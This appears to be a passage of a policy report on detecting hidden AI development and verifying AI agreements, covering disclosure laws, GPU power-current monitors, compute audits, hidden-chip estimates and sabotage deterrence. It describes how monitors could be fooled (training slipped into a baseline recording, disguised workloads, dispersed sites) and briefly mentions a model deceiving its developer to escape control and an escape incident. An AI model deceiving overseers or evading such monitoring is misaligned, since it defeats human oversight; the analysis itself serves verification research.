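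### Offices, job advertisements and compute contracts

Some people try to anticipate news about unreleased AI by watching AI companies' offices for late nights, full car parks and food deliveries. This resembles the old theory that pizza orders near the Pentagon rise before a military operation. A social media account that tracks those pizzerias became famous in June 2025, when it reported a surge shortly before Israel attacked Iran. One success proves little unless the watchers also recorded the busy evenings that were followed by nothing.

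Suppose a company makes one major breakthrough a year, and its offices have an 80 per cent chance of being unusually busy that week and a 30 per cent chance in any other week. Over 50 weeks, an observer who raised an alarm every busy week could expect about 0.8 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so only about 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but staff at a company with product launches every few weeks, outages and investors' deadlines have many reasons to work late. The KGB officers who counted lighted windows in London had the same problem. An observer watching the offices could also miss a breakthrough entirely, because AI agents can run experiments overnight in an empty building.

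A job advertisement for someone to contain AI agents that find security flaws suggests that the company has such agents or expects to have them. But companies hire months ahead, leave advertisements up after filling the job, and copy each other's job titles. A sudden change in what a company advertises, compared with its own past and with its competitors, would be more informative than any single advertisement, though it would still only show what the company plans to do, not what it has achieved.

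Compute contracts are harder to fake, particularly when they appear in a document that investors rely on. Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus for a stock market listing, in October 2026. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026) discusses the mounting compute commitments disclosed in the filing. American law makes a company liable for false statements in an S-1, so the figures deserve more trust than a remark in an interview.

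A contract for compute doesn't show how the company will use it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an imaginary company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 19 per cent for serving customers. After a deliberate slowdown, it uses 19 per cent for that research and 51 per cent for customers. If the company had one gigawatt of computers, the power available for capability research would fall from 640 to 190 megawatts, with no change in its contracts, buildings or total electricity use.

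### When silence breaks the law

Disclosure laws can make a company's silence more informative, because withholding a required report risks a penalty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law covers some unreleased AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

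Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a company had a serious incident in a given quarter. If the company would disclose an incident publicly 20 per cent of the time, hearing nothing lowers the public's estimate only to about 4 per cent. If it would obey a legal duty to tell the regulator 90 per cent of the time, receiving no report lowers the regulator's estimate to about 0.5 per cent. California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so the public cannot tell whether the regulator is silent because nothing happened or because it is keeping a report confidential.

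The inference also applies only to what the law defines as an incident. Most of California's categories require a death or an injury. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face hack began in a hacking test and caused no reported injuries, so it is unclear whether it would qualify. A company could therefore stay silent about a similar escape without breaking the law.

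The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes a threshold of training compute, or once the developer knows that it will. In principle, officials could therefore learn of a model before its release. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption covers models that a company uses only internally.

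Whistleblower protection helps when a company fails to report. SB 53 protects employees who raise serious dangers with the authorities or inside the company, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Most engineers do not have that job, and the law does not protect employees who talk to journalists, as the sources in the Axios story did. European whistleblower law now covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. IFP wants Congress to pass laws on both incident reporting and whistleblowers, which would replace differing state rules.

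Companies have mixed attitudes to disclosure. OpenAI says it is preparing a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, says the company has also worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. The two claims are compatible because a voluntary policy lets the company decide which incidents count as serious.

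### Listening to a chip's supply current

A regulator who is allowed inside a known data centre still has to check what its GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, are doing. The company might declare that a group of GPUs only answers customers' questions, while using some of them for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor clamped around a GPU's power cable could reveal this. The test used an Nvidia H200, which is closely related to the H100.

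Kimpson first recorded the current while the chip read prompts, generated text or sat idle, all of which were permitted. A statistical model learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged any five-second stretch that differed from them. It raised an alarm after flagging three of five consecutive stretches. Kimpson gave the model no examples of AI training, so the method did not depend on guessing how a company might disguise it.

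The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the stretches when the chip was generating text and 0.1 per cent of those when the chip was idle, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

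One false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip would scale to about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of text generation, and Kimpson's upper limit for that work is 6.3 alarms an hour per chip. Inspectors could investigate only alarms that lasted a long time or affected many chips at once, but they would then miss some short or scattered training.

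Earlier studies instead taught classifiers to recognise training from labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work on an H200. Kimpson reports that their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on unfamiliar families of models, but detected only 48 to 88 per cent of training under one disguise. A second test raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. Another classifier, which uses measurements from the chip itself, was 98 per cent accurate overall but only 43 per cent accurate against its hardest disguise.

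Kimpson also tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. The version trained on disguised examples detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with permitted work, but also misclassified every stretch of prompt reading as training. The other version wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading, but completely missed one of the three runs. An inspector choosing between them would not know in advance whether to expect false alarms or misses.

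The check on declared work is vulnerable to errors and tampering in the recording it starts from. If the inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so they soon discover the mistake. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. A small amount of training in the recording was enough to hide some later training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. These tests expose only some faulty monitors, because a monitor can detect open training and still miss disguised training.

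An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI kept the system in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inquiry needs agreed rules because the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as cheating, and will not deter anyone if they accept every claimed fault as an excuse.

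The experiment used one small model on one chip, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A frontier company would run many large models across thousands of chips and update them often, and inspectors would need a new recording for each kind of work. But Kimpson measured real hardware, whereas the test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* used simulated data.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

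Dean and Larsen propose checking a whole company through its records. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and the person or program that started it. It would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, estimate how many chips were idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the result.

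They concede that this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built yet, and Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing the plan on their organisation's blog, say they have little confidence in any particular detail.

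If the 6 per cent error refers to a company's total compute, an auditor could overlook 60,000 H100-equivalents at a company that has a million. The error would matter even more under the limit under discussion, which would restrict capability research to 15 per cent of compute. A company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the limit allows. Conversely, an honest company using 12 per cent might appear to be using 18 per cent, and face an accusation it could disprove only by opening its research to closer inspection.

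The proposal includes publishing descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those labelled as not improving capability, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capability research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define, since work on making a model safer can also make it more capable.

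One proposal would put the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for lying. The penalties would give executives a strong reason to check their figures, but they would not stop a group inside the company from hiding work from the executives, which is one of the risks the proposal lists.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that besides checking that a company accounts honestly for the chips an auditor can see, the auditor has to verify that the company is not using compute somewhere else. Since AI companies rent much of their compute, the auditor would need to compare the company's logs with cloud providers' bills and delivery records. A cluster rented under another firm's name could escape both the logs and the current sensors.

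## Estimates of how large a hidden state project could be

Two governments that agreed to slow AI development would each want to know how many chips the other had hidden. The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which six forecasters released on 9 July 2026. It describes "Plan A", under which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan and forecasts its effects, but the forecasters do not expect governments to adopt it.

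### What a year of preparation could hide

One estimate is that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and did so competently. This is an 80 per cent interval, which leaves a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the total at the end of 2025. The interval then corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate was about 1.5 million when the report came out, and China uses about 500,000 in the branch where it cheats. Even the median project could be hard to detect by satellite. With chips as efficient as those Google plans for Omaha, it would need about 300 megawatts, which a state could split among 30 sites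 of 10 megawatts each, near the size at which satellite searches start to fail.

The estimate assumes that the United States does a great deal of work competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes the steps. The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and they put auditors in the factories. They find existing chips by searching for very large data centres and checking the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Then they move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. According to the post, they could trace 98.5 per cent of chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is about twice the median estimate for a hidden project, so it is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

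Recent experience suggests that tracing could go worse than this. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 3.3 per cent of world compute at the time, and the low end of its range equals 1.4 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had about three years and sold to scattered companies, and a government would still have to collect the chips from them. But it shows that the estimate in *AI 2040* depends on controls working much better than American export controls have so far.

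"Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard. The United States might have gaps in sales records and a worried informant before it met that standard, and those would be enough for a government that acts on a 10 per cent probability of a hidden project. But honest record-keeping also leaves gaps, and American officials who had read that China could hide 1.5 per cent might take a gap of that size as proof that China had done so.

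China would need its own estimate of what the United States could hide. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so diverting a given fraction of them would produce a larger project than diverting the same fraction of China's.

### Estimates before and after detection

The figures for a hidden project's size do not account for the chance that it is found later. A team member's reply to a reader of *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* gives an estimate that does. In the reply, TED-AI means a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

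| Estimate | Figure | Allows for later detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute that China could divert | 0.1 to 1.4% | No |
| Median size of the hidden project | About 1.5 million H100-equivalents | No |
| Its compute compared with what leading developers had before the agreement | About 30 times less | No |
| Chance that it reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 | About 10% | Yes |

The 10 per cent estimate assumes that a project exists. If there were a 30 per cent chance that China would start one, the chance of a successful secret project would be 3 per cent. In the same reply, the team estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by 2040, so it worries much more about politics than about hidden chips.

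The team gives three reasons for its low figure. A secret project would struggle to stay hidden for so long, and it would have little compute. It would also struggle to use the expert-level AI systems that companies sell legally in the 2030s, because monitors would notice customers using them for AI research. The team also expects better lie detectors by 2040, and better ways to audit AI without exposing secrets. They think observers would probably find a project of this size even without such tools, though they are less sure of that.

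### Why a small share of compute means slow progress

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that a project with a tenth of the compute would progress six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

In the model behind this figure, a developer's AI improves each year by an amount equal to its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Cutting the compute to a tenth initially cuts the rate of progress to a tenth as well. But the software keeps improving, so when the smaller project eventually reaches a given level of capability, it has better software than the larger project had at that level. This makes up for some of the missing chips. It can't make up for all of them, because a project with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and so improves its software more slowly. If a project has k times less compute, the long-run slowdown N works out as:

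N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research depends on compute, and b measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. For illustration, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a tenfold cut in compute causes a sixfold slowdown. With the same a, the slowdown would be fourfold if improvements never got harder to find (b = 0), and would approach tenfold if they got harder extremely fast.

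With the same values, a project with 30 times less compute would be slower by a factor of about 14. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement. If a leading developer was about one year away in 2029, the hidden project would need about 14 years. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's summary, in which the hidden chips take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

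### The same calculation with other assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last column uses an invented 10 per cent chance of detection each year.

| Assumption | Compute gap | Years needed | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's best guesses | 30 times | 14 | 23% |
| A tenfold cut slows progress only 3.5 times | 30 times | 6.4 | 51% |
| China hides 3.3% of world compute, the share Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved | 7 times | 4.5 | 62% |
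| A new algorithm reduces the compute needed tenfold | 3 times | 2.4 | 78% |

These figures are rough because they extend a rule that the team estimated for tenfold cuts and assume that a better algorithm has the same effect as extra chips. But they show why the conclusion is fragile. Anything that speeds up a hidden project also leaves observers less time to find it, so a moderate error in one input can change the estimate from probable failure to probable success.

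The inputs are also judgements, since nobody has measured a covert AI project. Larsen reports that many members of the team had different intuitions while writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. He attributes most of the uncertainty about the slowdown to disagreement over how fast AI software is improving now. Researchers could study that rate without knowing anything about secret projects.

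The estimates may be too pessimistic because they leave out chip failure. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a project would have 35 per cent of them left after ten years. It could replace them only by diverting or making more, which would give auditors another chance to notice.

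### Better algorithms and stolen models

The most serious objection concerns algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research and a hidden project would learn of every advance at once. Another reader in the same discussion thought that researchers would probably find a fundamentally more efficient way to build AI, which would make limits on large data centres much less useful. Plan A tries to reduce this danger by making legal AI projects progress more through additional chips and less through better algorithms, since a secret project can't copy a million chips the way it can copy an idea.

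A tenfold improvement is plausible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and occasionally ten times as much. Defenders of Plan A reply that most such advances help only developers with a lot of compute. That would limit what a small laboratory could gain, but the project in *AI 2040* would have enough compute to use methods that work only at large scale. Its 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be nearly three times as much compute as xAI owned at the end of 2025.

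Some readers worried about a completely new design, perhaps modelled on the brain, that needs far less compute than today's systems. The team answers that such leaps are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is a fair use of a base rate, but it is less reassuring for the 2030s, when millions of expert-level AI systems would be available in the scenario, although regulators would restrict their use in AI research.

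A hidden project could also steal a finished model, or train its own model on a legal model's answers, a method called distillation. Either would let it skip much of the work included in the slowdown calculation. Larsen lists both as open problems. In the scenario, the governments resume development in January 2030 because they are confident they can prevent theft, and Larsen says they should stay paused without that confidence.

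### When the declared chips are the danger

How much a hidden project matters depends on how advanced other projects are. According to one reply from the AI Futures Project, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because legal projects would be far ahead of it. It might gain a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry and stopped developing AI.

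A reader who preferred dismantling argued the opposite. If a secret project built a superior AI in a world full of data centres and robots, the AI could try to take control of them. Without them, it would have to build its own, and other countries would notice. This reader also put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. That figure assumes a world so alarmed that governments have destroyed their own chip-making machines, so it doesn't apply directly to Plan A. Spread over ten years, it would imply about an 11 per cent chance of detection per year.

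Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a related criticism. During the agreement, companies would accumulate enormous numbers of chips, and regulators would forbid them to use some of the algorithms they had published. A company or government that broke the rules could immediately run those algorithms on the accumulated chips, and Forethought warns that it might have superintelligence within a week. The danger would then come from those chips rather than from the hidden 1 per cent that observers had spent years searching for.

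The plan's answer is an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, which lets each side destroy the other's declared data centres if the agreement breaks down. Larsen also considers a version of the plan that limits chips more than algorithms. It would leave less compute for a cheat to seize, and he thinks it would be easier to enforce.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches that governments could eventually use to monitor declared chips. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches are designed for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and much of the technology still needs research.

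Several layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. But each layer can also raise false alarms. The next table assumes each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a year when nobody is cheating.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught | False alarms in an honest year |
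|---|---|---|
| Any one layer reports a problem | 88% | 11% |
| At least two layers report a problem | 58% | 0.6% |

Requiring two reports nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than 40 per cent of violations. One report could therefore trigger an inspection, while a public accusation could require two.

These figures are too optimistic if one weakness can defeat every layer. For example, an inspected state might compromise the factory that makes both the chips and the monitoring devices, while its security service intimidates the staff. If there is a 20 per cent chance of such a general failure, and the layers are otherwise independent, they will miss 29 per cent of violations instead of 12 per cent. A seventh layer of the same quality would reduce this only to 27 per cent, and adding more layers could never bring it below 20 per cent. The governments would gain more by buying monitoring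 devices from a different manufacturer, or by giving witnesses a safe way to leave the country.

A hidden site avoids half of the detection layers. Nobody can attach a monitoring device to a chip whose location is unknown, and built-in security features help only if they keep working on diverted chips. With only the three layers that rely on people, the chance of missing the site rises to 34 per cent, even if those layers are independent. Technical monitoring would still slow a hidden project by preventing it from borrowing declared computers.

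The risk of detection can also discourage a state from trying. Let G be what a government expects to gain from a successful secret project, L what it would lose if others caught it, and d the chance of detection. Cheating is unattractive if d × L is greater than (1 − d) × G, or equivalently if d is greater than G/(G + L). A 66 per cent chance of detection would therefore deter a government that valued the gain at less than about twice the loss. Nuclear inspections often have to deter only states that want a modest arsenal for protection. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value success at nine times the loss, and only a chance of detection above 90 per cent would deter it.

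Better detection technology may also change how states cheat instead of stopping them. AI developers could respond to better satellites by spreading their chips over more sites, which would slow their work somewhat but make them harder to find. Uranium enrichment likewise became harder to find after it moved into small centrifuge halls.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could face a penalty for cheating even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will forcibly stop any rival that tries to dominate through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the reasoning is that states would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence.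 They would therefore attack its data centres with cyberweapons, or even bomb the computers and power supplies it needs for training. Because both sides would expect such attacks, neither would start trying to dominate through AI.

The threat works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines which developments should trigger an attack. It quotes a defender of MAIM who proposes as a trigger a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, a process that "would likely take months and be discernible". The claim is plausible for a project in a large known data centre, where a rival may have spies. But satellite images and electricity use would look much the same whether the chips were doing AI research or serving customers, so the rival would depend on human sources or stolen records.

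The chance of detecting a hidden project depends heavily on how long it runs. If a rival had a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing automated research, it would detect a six-month effort 88 per cent of the time, but the one-week effort that worries Forethought less than 10 per cent of the time. The two forecasts concern different situations, because Forethought describes a world that has stockpiled chips and algorithms for years. Deterrence by sabotage could therefore work reasonably well now but stop working later in a long pause.

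Sabotage is an even weaker threat against a hidden project, because an attacker has to know where the chips are. If they are spread across 30 small sites, destroying one would leave the other 29. The threat of sabotage gives even innocent developers a reason to bury their data centres or keep their locations secret, so finding such a site would be weaker evidence of a dangerous project.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions whether the threatened state would need to attack. China could probably steal an American model, and it could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate against a more advanced enemy. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have less reason to risk a war over a data centre, and American developers would have less reason to hold back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is more sympathetic. He considers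 the proposal interesting and far from crazy if its assumptions hold, but points out that several must hold for the threat to be both necessary and sufficient.

### Sabotaging a project that does not exist

MAIM also requires that rivals not see dangerous projects where none exist. Nuclear deterrence has had false alarms too, but a nuclear attack, the event it is meant to punish, is unmistakable once it has happened. A dangerous AI project might never become that obvious, and a rival has to sabotage it before it succeeds.

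A government might estimate a 5 per cent chance each year that its rival starts a dangerous project. If its intelligence service would detect 60 per cent of such projects but wrongly report one in 5 per cent of the years without one, only about 39 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Over a decade, there would be nearly a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the government attacked on every alarm, a false one would lead it to attack a rival that was keeping to the rules. The risk would be higher if two governments were watching each other.

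Supporters of MAIM can reply that an attack could be milder than bombing. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses that starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. Milder responses need weaker evidence, which is a good argument for having the ladder, but covert sabotage creates false alarms of its own. Large data centres often fail for ordinary reasons, as the one in Abilene did in its first winter. An operator that expected sabotage could mistake a power fault for an attack, and its government might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

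Open procedures would reduce this risk. If the two governments agreed in advance to exchange records and admit inspectors after an unexplained failure or a suspicious report, they could check an alarm before acting on it. Mutually assured compute destruction under Plan A has a similar advantage over MAIM, because both sides already know where the declared data centres are and can monitor their activity. Neither arrangement would help the governments locate undeclared chips.
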